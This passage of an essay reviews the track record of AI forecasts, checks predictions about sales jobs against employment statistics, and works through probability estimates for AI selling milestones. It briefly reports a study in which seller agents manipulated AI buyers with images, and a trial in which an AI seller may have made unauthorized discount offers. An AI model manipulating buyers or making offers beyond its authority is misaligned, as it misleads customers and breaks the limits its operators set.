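Surveys avoid some of these problems because the people running them choose whom to ask. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first in a series of larger surveys, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later surveys in the series had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond to the 2023 survey.

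Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. For example, someone might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points to get that person's probability for every year, then average everyone's curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

The wording of the question has a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents supplied years for given probabilities, and their even-odds date was 17 years away. The other half supplied probabilities for given years, and their even-odds date was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. Anyone asking a colleague when AI will match salespeople should probably ask both ways.

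The headline date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. The wording can't explain the jump, because even the more cautious half in 2023 gave an earlier date than the whole 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed people's minds. Experts have also moved their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people from the 2016 survey were asked again in 2019, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

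Forecasts for particular tasks were much steadier. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. A forecast about one well-defined skill, such as selling in web chat, may therefore depend less on current sentiment than a forecast about AI in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, now runs a panel that answers new questions in regular waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute repeated one of its 2025 questions. Repeating questions will make it easier to tell whether a change in the forecasts comes from experts changing their minds or from researchers asking different experts.

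### Forecasts that were too late

The best-known example of AI arriving early is the board game Go. In May 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, told *Wired* that beating a top player might take ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years later, in March 2016. Coulom's forecast is a fairer example than the one people often give, which is that AI researchers expected a machine to beat the best players around 2027 and it happened within about two years. That date comes from a 2016 survey question about a program that had practiced on no more games than a top human player, whereas AlphaGo had trained on millions.

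Some forecasts from the 2016 survey can be scored. Researchers expected AI to translate languages about as well as an amateur by 2024, which seems roughly right. They expected it to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could write passable ones when it launched in November 2022.

Tournaments provide better evidence because the organizers fix the questions in advance and score every answer. In 2022, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. Across the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. But both underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more, according to the Forecasting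 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Their largest reported miss was in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This miss alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. Together with the other underestimates, it suggests that they were too confident that progress would be slow.

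More recent forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked its panel about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. Progress that the panel expected to take five years seems to have taken a few months at most, though later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

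### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters do quite well when they have recent scores to work from and look only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of the highest results AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
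| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the starting scores make the forecasts look bolder than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

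The same people were worse at predicting how the world would respond to AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish about AI, with half of them expecting it to outperform people at every task by 2030.

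### How the record can mislead

The table compares some of these forecasts by slip ratio, which is above 1 when the forecast date was too early.

| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 4 |
| Simon, any work a person can do | 1960 | 20 years | At least 3.3 |
| Turing, imitation game | 1950 | 50 years | At most 1.5 |
| Michie's poll, adult human level | 1972 | 50 years | At least 1.1 if still unmet |
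| 2016 survey, high-school essays | 2016 | 10 years | About 0.7 |
| Coulom, Go | 2014 | 10 years | About 0.2 |

The table exaggerates the shift from forecasts that were far too optimistic to forecasts that are far too pessimistic. The old forecasts are famous largely because they failed. Lists of failed AI forecasts rarely mention Shannon, or the people in Michie's poll who expected to wait more than 50 years. Lists of experts whom AI surprised are also selective, because people rarely write about a translation forecast that came true roughly on time.

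Timing also distorts the recent results, because a long-range forecast can prove too cautious well before its date but can't prove too optimistic until that date has passed. The survey's date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task may still be too early. The fairest evidence comes from sets of questions whose deadlines have all passed, such as the five benchmarks for 2025. Those results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI, but only slightly.

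Definitions can change before anyone scores the forecast. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high during 2025. The result would have been useful evidence about AI salespeople, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April, so the forecast can't be scored.

Forecasters are also poor judges of their own records. When a philosopher asked Simon about the chess prediction in 1998, Simon called all four of the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers check forecasts from a 1999 book by Ray Kurzweil. The forecasts were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. A company that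 sells AI sales agents shouldn't be the one to decide whether its forecast came true.

### Why some forecasts are too early and others too late

The early forecasters had almost no progress to measure. In 1957, as Simon acknowledged, there were very few working programs of the kind he had in mind, and the best chess programs knew only the rudiments of the game. The forecasters also greatly underestimated how much computing power they would need. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

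By contrast, most of the forecasts that set too late a date were about skills at which AI was already improving quickly. Shannon warned in 1963 that people tend to extend progress in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their forecasts are too cautious. The panel that expected 33% on the programming test by 2030 may have made this mistake.

The scope of a forecast also matters. A forecast that machines will do "any work that a man can do" comes true only when they can do the hardest work, so one stubborn problem can delay it for decades. A forecast about a single exam or game doesn't depend on solving harder tasks elsewhere. But forecasts about narrow tasks can also be too optimistic. Chess was as narrow a task as Go, and it took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected.

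It also helps to know whether the remaining work needs a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting the results of steady effort and bad at predicting insights. So when a forecast depends on an insight, widening the range of dates makes more sense than moving the whole range later.

These explanations are hard to separate because nearly all the forecasts that were much too early were made when computers were slow and research budgets were small. Self-driving cars show that forecasts can still be too early when money is plentiful and the technology is improving, if the task requires near-perfect reliability on real roads.

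Selling by web chat has most of the features of the tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast, because it happens in text, each conversation has a measurable result, and the underlying models are improving quickly. Long business sales look more like the "any work" in Simon's forecast, because they combine many skills and nobody has a record of AI's progress at them. Both kinds of selling also depend on how customers react, and the forecasts for 2025 underestimated how much customers would spend and overestimated public worry.

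## Checking forecasts about sales jobs against what happened

Forecasts about sales jobs have been less accurate than recent forecasts about what AI can do. The boldest was that a million business salespeople in the United States would lose their jobs by 2020, but the number of such jobs rose. Telemarketing jobs did fall by almost 90% between 2000 and 2025, but most of that decline happened before current language models existed. Official employment figures so far show no clear sign of AI replacing salespeople.

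### A million lost jobs by 2020

In April 2015, Forrester's *Death of a (B2B) Salesman* forecast that a million Americans who sell to businesses would lose their jobs by 2020. According to destinationCRM's *Death of a (B2B) Salesman?* (2015), about 4.5 million people did this work, so the forecast meant that more than one in five would lose their jobs.

Forrester's *One Million B2B Sales Jobs Eliminated By 2020* attributes the predicted losses to online ordering, not AI. It reports that nearly 75% of business buyers preferred to buy online, while only 25% of business suppliers actively sold that way. Forrester expected more suppliers to sell online and drop their "order takers", the salespeople who handle simple products that need no explanation.

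Two years later, Forrester announced that a follow-up report had validated the forecast. The evidence included a rise from 53% to 68% in the share of business buyers who preferred to do their own research instead of dealing with a salesperson. It also included savings at companies such as Coca-Cola from moving customers online, but no count of salespeople.

Forrester's *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions* later reported that the United States had 158,000 more business sales jobs in 2020 than in 2012, even after the pandemic's job losses. A slip ratio would make this forecast look better than it was, because it treats a failed prediction as a late one, and the number of jobs had grown instead of shrinking.

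Forrester attributes its miss to businesses buying more services, which are harder to sell through a website than goods. Jobs selling services grew, jobs selling goods fell slightly, and low-paid telemarketing jobs fell most. Forrester published the miss itself, which few forecasters do.

Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with AI. In 2015 the software worked, buyers said they wanted it and it saved money, but sales employment grew because there was more to sell. Even a forecaster who is sure of the date by which AI will match a competent salesperson can't say how many salespeople will have jobs the year after.

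### Forecasts that are hard to score

In 2011 Gartner, another research firm, forecast that by 2020 customers would "manage 85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human", according to Digital Leadership Associates' *Do you think we will ever manage our B2B relationships*. People still repeat this sentence, which seems to come from a brochure for a Gartner event. By 2018, Digital Leadership Associates considered the forecast almost true.

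Nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, because it doesn't define a relationship or how to measure 85% of one. Someone who checks a bank balance on an app 20 times a month and phones the bank once makes about 95% of those contacts without a human. But if the phone call was about a mortgage, most of what the bank earned from that customer that month may have depended on a person.

Gartner (2020) forecast that 80% of sales interactions between businesses would take place in digital channels by 2025. Its reason was that 33% of all buyers, and 44% of millennials, wanted to buy without a seller. Emails and video calls from human sellers presumably count as digital interactions, so the forecast could come true even if no salesperson lost work.

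The most famous estimates come from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013). In *The Future of Employment*, they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. They gave telemarketers a 99% probability and retail salespeople 92%. Their model considered how much a job depends on bottlenecks to automation, such as finger dexterity and persuasion. A sketch of this idea in *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* uses the telemarketer as the example of a job that is easy to automate because it needs almost no perception or handling of objects.

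Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible within perhaps a decade or two, a period that lasts until 2033. They did not estimate how many people would lose their jobs, so employment figures can't refute them. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues criticize such estimates for leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how fast firms adopt a technology. They also note that the widespread job losses people feared in the 2010s have not happened.

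### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that AI would outperform people at working in retail by 2031. The median answer was ten years (2026) among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and about 20 years (2036) among those who had been undergraduates in North America. The same two groups were less than half a year apart on truck drivers, so neither was simply more optimistic about everything.

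The Asian group's date, 2026, has arrived and looks too early for the whole job, because a shop assistant also fetches shoes from the stockroom and folds sweaters, which no web-chat agent can do. The date may turn out to be about right for the conversational part of selling.

In 2016, survey respondents gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by about 2138. Grace and colleagues report that this date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Because it shifted by 48 years in one year, it is a poor basis for choosing a career.

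The survey's respondents were told to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, with jury service as the example. The survey's date therefore doesn't account for any customers who buy only from people, whereas a trial with real buyers does.

Telephone banking was the survey task most similar to selling by phone. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 16 researchers estimated when AI could provide phone banking. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was six years, but individual answers ranged from one year to 30. The surveys took place in 2016 and 2019, so the median date was 2025 at the latest. Voice agents had become good at simulated customer service by the autumn of 2026, so the forecast was probably not far off, though judging it fairly would require comparing the agents with human bank staff.

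### What happened to sales jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest detailed count, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), is for May 2025. The table compares it with the bureau's figures for May 2013, four months before Frey and Osborne published their estimates.

| Occupation in the United States | May 2013 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 231,900 | 58,430 | −75% |
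| Retail salespeople | 4,485,180 | 3,897,860 | −13% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives | 1,756,600 | 1,522,990 | −13% |
| Insurance sales agents | 354,460 | 479,100 | +35% |
| Sales representatives for most other services | 760,980 | 1,256,010 | +65% |
| All sales occupations | 14,068,190 | 13,424,300 | −5% |

Frey and Osborne were right that telemarketing was in more danger than retail sales. But their probabilities for the two jobs were close, at 99% and 92%, while telemarketing lost three-quarters of its workers and retail sales lost about an eighth.

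Telemarketing was declining long before 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put the number of telemarketers at 461,890. That number had halved by 2013 and halved again by May 2020, when the Bureau counted 117,610. By 2025 it had halved a third time.

These halvings took 13 years, seven years and five years, so the decline is speeding up. It had already sped up before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so it must have had other causes. Likely ones include the national Do Not Call registry, which opened in 2003, cheaper call centers abroad, and people no longer answering calls from unknown numbers. If the number had kept falling after 2020 at the same yearly rate as between 2013 and 2020, about 72,000 telemarketers would have been left in 2025. The actual number was about 14,000 lower. That difference is a rough upper estimate of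 how many of these jobs language models had replaced by then, though other causes could explain all of it.

So most telemarketing jobs disappeared because firms and customers gave up on much of the work, without any AI proving that it could sell as well as a competent person on the phone. Official forecasters expect the decline to slow. According to O*NET's *National Employment Trends 41-9041.00*, the number of jobs should fall from 67,400 in 2024 to 52,500 in 2034. The May 2025 count already showed more than half of that drop, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

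The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counted 3,894,760 retail salespeople. The bureau's *Occupational employment and wages in 2014* (2015) reported 4.6 million, but by 2025 the number had fallen back to almost exactly its 2002 level. Online shopping and the pandemic are much more likely causes of the fall than AI, which does hardly any selling inside shops. The bureau projects little or no change in retail sales jobs between 2023 and 2033.

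Jobs selling goods to businesses fell while jobs selling them services grew by almost half a million, which fits Forrester's explanation. The two main groups of sales representatives together were about 10% larger in 2025 than in 2013, so the predicted loss of a million jobs still hadn't happened five years after the deadline.

The detailed counts react slowly to change because each one combines surveys from three years. The number of full-time sales workers is a quicker measure. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, shows that it fell from 9.28 million in 2021 to 8.90 million in 2024, then recovered slightly to 9.02 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 9.16 million, about 2% more than a year earlier. AI sellers have improved since March, so these figures can't rule out losses later in 2026, but they count against the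 claim that AI is already emptying sales departments.

### What companies report in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of AI taking over a sales team's work comes from Vercel, which sells tools for building websites and AI agents. Ten of its employees used to answer inquiries from potential customers and decide which were worth pursuing. Jeanne Grosser, the chief operating officer, said in a podcast interview that an AI agent now does this work and one person checks it. The share of inquiries that turned into sales opportunities stayed the same. One engineer built the agent, spending about a quarter of their working time on it, and after six weeks the company was confident enough to switch.

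This is good evidence that AI can sort and answer incoming inquiries, but it isn't a randomized trial, and Vercel benefits when people believe in AI agents. The agent also replies at any hour, while inquiries that arrived at night used to wait until someone came to work, so an AI with weaker sales skills could match the old conversion rate just by replying sooner. The agent doesn't close sales, and Vercel didn't shrink its sales force, because the other nine people moved to contacting new customers.

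Some companies are hiring more salespeople as they use more AI. *My industry wants you to gut your sales team* (Bennaceur, 2026) describes EliseAI, which sells AI to housing and health care businesses. Its sales team grew 74% in a year, and it plans to double the team over the next 12 months. All its salespeople use AI, and a vice president says this has tripled the productivity of the ones who close deals. If each salesperson brings in more money, a growing company has a reason to hire another.

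Bennaceur runs a company that makes AI software for sales teams, and EliseAI is one of its customers, so neither is neutral. Bennaceur admits that the figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of a strong product or a growing market. Bennaceur also quotes a competing pitch that is no more neutral, another vendor's advertisement promising to replace a $90,000 sales employee with an AI agent.

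The best-known reversal was in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Selling is different work, but the case shows that a firm may take a year or more to discover that its first results were misleading.

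AI may also raise the standard it has to match. Bennaceur cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers. With suggestions from an AI assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, and those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted workers with more than six. If typical salespeople get similar help, an AI working alone will have to match people who are using AI. People considering training as salespeople may also need less time to become competent.

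Getting a first job may be harder, though. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the effects on employment and pay were below 1%. These figures cover many occupations, so they are only weak evidence about sales.

Gartner's newest forecast is that by 2028 AI agents will outnumber human sellers ten to one, but fewer than 40% of sellers will say the agents have made them more productive. *Sales leaders risk AI agent sprawl* (Davison, 2026) reports the forecast along with Gartner's advice on avoiding this outcome, and Gartner sells advice of this kind. The ten-to-one ratio will be hard to check, because a company with 20 salespeople could reach 200 agents by counting every small program that drafts an email. A survey in 2028 could settle the productivity part. This forecast is more cautious than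 Gartner's forecasts from 2011 and 2020 because it separates having the technology from benefiting from it.

### What can delay adoption

Law affects phone selling much more than web chat. The EU requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI, except where this is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned companies from passing off an online bot as a person in order to sell to people. A shop can satisfy both laws with a sentence at the top of the chat window telling customers they are talking to an AI.

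American rules on calls are a bigger obstacle. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a company generally needs a consumer's consent before an AI calls to sell something. People who get illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company knowingly broke the law. Making 10,000 illegal calls could cost the company at least $5 million. A human can still make many of the same calls without that consent, within the Do Not Call rules.

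The restriction doesn't apply when the customer calls the company, which helps explain why firms such as Centerfield use AI to answer calls from people looking for insurance. The restriction also limits how researchers can test the phone milestone in the United States. They would have to recruit customers who had agreed to AI calls, and those customers may be friendlier to AI than most. For a fair comparison, the human sellers would have to call people from the same list.

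Connecting an AI to a company's records can take longer than getting it to talk well. An agent that can't see whether a sofa is in stock, or what a customer complained about last month, will lose sales however fluent it is. Dan Gottlieb of Gartner told Davison that if a company's systems are fragmented, its agents "will scale the fragmentation". Vercel's six weeks are probably close to the fastest possible, because the company builds this kind of software itself. EliseAI also builds some of its own tools, which most furniture shops can't do.

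Some customers also want a person. In Gartner's 2020 figures, only a third of business buyers wanted to buy without a seller, so presumably most of the rest saw some value in having one. Even the buyers who want no seller may not want an AI one, because they may dislike being sold to and might prefer a clear price list and an order button. AI sellers therefore compete with good websites as well as with human staff, and some firms may never need an AI seller.

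### When the buyer is an AI too

So far the forecast has been for conversations with human customers. Personal assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can now shop for their users, so an AI seller may be talking to another program. Before these assistants appeared, Gartner (2023) expected smart products to make 100 million customer service requests by 2024 and advised companies to handle such "machine customers" through chatbots.

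Researchers at Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, had AI agents negotiate with each other over the purchase of a vehicle, covering ten points such as price, warranty and delivery date (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Meet*). Agents that had been told what the other side cared about could identify its priorities with more than 70% accuracy, but they didn't use this to bargain. Sellers conceded the models, colors and interiors that buyers wanted, while the price moved by less than $1,000. Telling sellers the buyer's priorities made their results worse and raised the share of failed deals from 13% to 22%.

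A good human salesperson who learned that a customer badly wanted a red car would ask for something in return. This failure may not matter in web chat, where prices are usually fixed, but it is another bad sign for long business sales, where sellers must trade price against contract length, support and other terms.

In 450 simulated scenarios with six models, a seller agent was about 17% more persuasive to AI buyers when it added product photos or social media posts as images than when it used text alone. LinkedIn-style posts, however, made the buyers more skeptical. More capable models were easier to manipulate with images, so better AI buyers won't necessarily be harder to persuade.

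Comparing AI with a human salesperson means little when the customer is a program. A program doesn't need to be put at ease, and it can question 50 shops at once, which human chat staff couldn't keep up with. An AI seller would win easily for reasons unrelated to conversational skill. The milestones therefore have to count only human buyers, and researchers will need a way to identify them, because an AI assistant shopping for someone may look like an ordinary visitor.

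If AI assistants take over much of everyday shopping, the web-chat milestone will cover a shrinking share of sales. Salespeople could then lose work even if no AI ever sells to people as well as they do, much as Forrester once expected them to lose work to order forms.

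## Putting a date on the milestone, with a worked example

To put a date on the milestone, a forecaster estimates how long the remaining work should take and then allows for the chance that it takes much longer. With the illustrative inputs here, the chance that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2030 is about 77% for web chat, 44% for phone selling and 14% for long business sales. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and redo the calculation in a few minutes.

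### The procedure

1. Write down the milestone, including who will judge it.
2. Work out how much of it trials have already shown, and forecast only the rest.
3. Estimate the remaining wait from current progress.
4. Correct that estimate using similar past cases.
5. Give probabilities for several dates instead of naming one.
6. List the results that would change those probabilities, and by how much.

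The best evidence that habits like these help comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each question, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date, had a deadline and a clear answer. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project randomly chose some volunteers to receive less than an hour of training in probability, common biases and the use of past cases. Their accuracy scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers, depending on the year.

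Of the principles taught in the training, only comparing the question with past cases was clearly linked to better forecasts. When trained volunteers said they had used it, their average error score was 0.17, compared with 0.37 when they named no principle. However, the volunteers chose their own questions, and questions with obvious precedents may be easier to forecast.

For the estimate from current progress, a simple trend is often better than an expert's opinion. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes an earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, in which extending each case's recent trend beat all the human experts.

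Extrapolating a trend also worked well for a recent AI milestone, matching top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that AI was 0.017 points behind on the institute's own benchmark and had gained 0.015 points in a year. That trend put the match in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. AI had probably caught up by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, so the result isn't certain, but Silver's estimate looks far too long.

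Nobody has a similar series for selling to real customers, so the first estimate has to rely more on judgment. People's judgments about their own projects tend to be too optimistic. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that people treat each problem as unique and base their forecasts on their plans. The blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes the paper's story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a high-school course on decision-making and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then admitted that no similar team they could think of had finished in under seven years, and the work ended up taking eight.

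Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, advises starting with past cases and then adjusting for the details of the present one. The calculation below gives the same answer in either order. But people tend to stay close to their first estimate, so it is safer to decide how much weight past delays deserve before estimating the wait.

Exact probabilities and regular revision also help. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks making more forecasts on the same question second among the habits and traits linked to accuracy, behind a good record in the same field. Averaging several people's forecasts helps too, and AI systems can now supply some of them. But Kokotajlo notes that political events seem fairly predictable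 up to two years ahead and much less so at five or ten, so a probability for 2036 is far less reliable than one for 2028.

### A worked example

Suppose current progress suggests an even chance that AI will reach a milestone within two years. A forecaster who remembers the missed predictions for driverless cars gives equal weight to two cases. In the first, progress continues at its current pace and the median wait is two years. In the second, the milestone takes five times as long, as happened with the worst driverless-car predictions, and the median wait is ten years.

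A simple formula gives the chance that the milestone has arrived after t years, when the median wait is m years:

P(arrived by t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves with each median wait that passes. Within four years, the chances are:

Progress holds: 1 − 2^(−4/2) = 75%

Fivefold delay: 1 − 2^(−4/10) ≈ 24%

Equal weight: 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 24% ≈ 50%

The combined forecast therefore has a median of about four years. Averaging the two medians would have given six years, by which time the combined chance is already 61%. Because of the delayed case, however, the combined chance takes 23 years to reach 90%.

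The weight on the delayed case matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Weight on the fivefold delay | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 97% | 2 years |
| One sixth | 44% | 67% | 89% | 2.4 years |
| One half | 31% | 50% | 73% | 4.1 years |
| Three quarters | 22% | 37% | 62% | 6.6 years |
| All | 13% | 24% | 50% | 10 years |

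Equal weight is a severe assumption. Of the six driving forecasts with a slip ratio, only Musk's from 2015 has a ratio above five so far, which suggests a weight of about one sixth. GM's ratio is still rising, but most recent forecasts about AI in general gave dates that were about right or too late. A weight of one half makes sense only when the causes of the driving delay are clearly present.

### Problems with a constant rate

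The formula assumes that until the milestone happens, the chance of it happening in the next month stays the same. With a two-year median, that chance is about 3%. This is too high at first, because a trial that nobody has started can't produce a result next month. It is probably too low later, because the models keep improving.

A forecaster who uses a single median also learns nothing from waiting. After ten years without success, the formula still gives a 50% chance of success in the next two. Using two cases partly fixes this. If four years pass without the milestone, the weight on the delayed case should rise from 50% to 75%, because a long wait is much more likely in that case. The chance of reaching the milestone within the next four years, which was 50% at the start, then falls to 37%.

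The formula also always reaches 100% eventually, even though some forecasts never come true. Ford never launched its robotaxi, and the million American sales jobs that Forrester expected to disappear by 2020 are still there.

Two small changes make the formula more realistic. The forecaster starts counting time only after the shortest period in which someone could run the necessary trial, and multiplies the result by the chance that the milestone will ever happen.

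### Inputs for three milestones

The table gives illustrative inputs for the three milestones, counted from December 2026. The milestones require an independent trial, so these are forecasts of when AI will be proven able to do the job, and it may be able to do it earlier.

| Milestone | Shortest time for a trial | Median wait after that if progress holds | Weight on a fivefold delay | Chance it never happens |
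|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat, with disclosure | 6 months | 1 year | One tenth | 10% |
| Phone selling | 1 year | 2 years | One third | 10% |
| Business sale lasting months | 2 years | 4 years | One half | 20% |

For web chat, a forecaster should count much of the work as already done. In Tannenbaum's trial, an AI that told customers what it was converted them about as well as typical chat staff, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive in text than champion debaters. The remaining step is an independent trial that meets all the milestone's conditions. The table allows six months for it, because Tannenbaum's trial lasted five and returns take another month to come in.

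The ban on unauthorized offers could be the hardest condition to meet. Tannenbaum reports that auditors found no such offers in a random sample of 2,000 Javo conversations. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as one in 670, or about 18 unauthorized offers in a trial with 12,400 AI conversations. The safeguard against unauthorized discounts also led to pauses at two of the 100 sites, though the paper doesn't identify which agent was responsible. This risk is one reason to allow a 10% chance that AI never meets the milestone as written. Another is that shoppers may hand their chats over to AI assistants before anyone runs the trial.

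Phone selling has no comparable trial. The telesales agent that Kaewtawee and colleagues built in 2025 sold to people who were following a script. To improve its objection handling and its push for the sale, the researchers rewrote its instructions and trained it on 50 product questions and answers and roughly a dozen examples of well-handled objections. Its scores for both skills rose by roughly 20%, and it finished only slightly behind the human in the hardest scenario, which involved a complaining customer. A two-year median seems reasonable because such a small effort closed so much of the gap, especially as voice models have improved a lot since then.

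The phone forecast includes a one-third chance of a long delay, mainly because customers may hang up when told the caller is an AI, however well it sells. A trial would also probably take at least a year, because it needs about 60,000 calls and, in the United States, the customers must have agreed to calls from an AI.

For long business sales, a forecaster can count almost nothing as achieved. These sales are difficult for language models partly because they involve many people and take a long time. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) describes a further difficulty, that real business conversations often leave important signals unstated. For example, a buyer who promises to "take this back to the team" may be saying no. Su and colleagues found that results for follow-up selling depended heavily on which model played the customer, so simulations can't yet replace real deals.

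Models also struggle with the office work in these sales. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes how Rox, which sells AI for sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 simulated sales tasks. The leading models fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, and almost none of those in sales development, the job of finding and qualifying customers. GPT-5.5 completed every sales development task in Salesforce's test, so the score depends heavily on how hard the test is.

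Even with the wider margin, a trial of business sales needs about 3,200 deals from many companies, and each deal takes three months or more, so the trial would probably take at least two years. The four-year median after that is little more than a guess.

### Results for the three milestones

The phone forecast for the end of 2030 shows how the calculation works. Four years remain, and the trial takes at least one, which leaves three:

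Progress holds: 1 − 2^(−3/2) ≈ 65%

Fivefold delay: 1 − 2^(−3/10) ≈ 19%

Combined: (2/3 × 65% + 1/3 × 19%) × 0.9 ≈ 44%

The same method gives the other results.

| Milestone | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat, with disclosure | 54% | 77% | 87% |
| Phone selling | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Business sale lasting months | Close to 0% | 14% | 40% |

These figures are illustrations, and the business ones are the weakest. Halving the four-year median would raise the chance for 2030 from 14% to 25%, and doubling it would lower it to 8%. The order of the three milestones is more reliable than any of the percentages, because it holds under most reasonable inputs.

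### What would change the forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises decision-makers to set observable triggers for revising their plans. Forecasters should do the same before the evidence arrives, when they have no result to explain away. Tannenbaum's plan for the website trial, for example, listed what would count as failure, including human staff outselling Javo by more than the margin.

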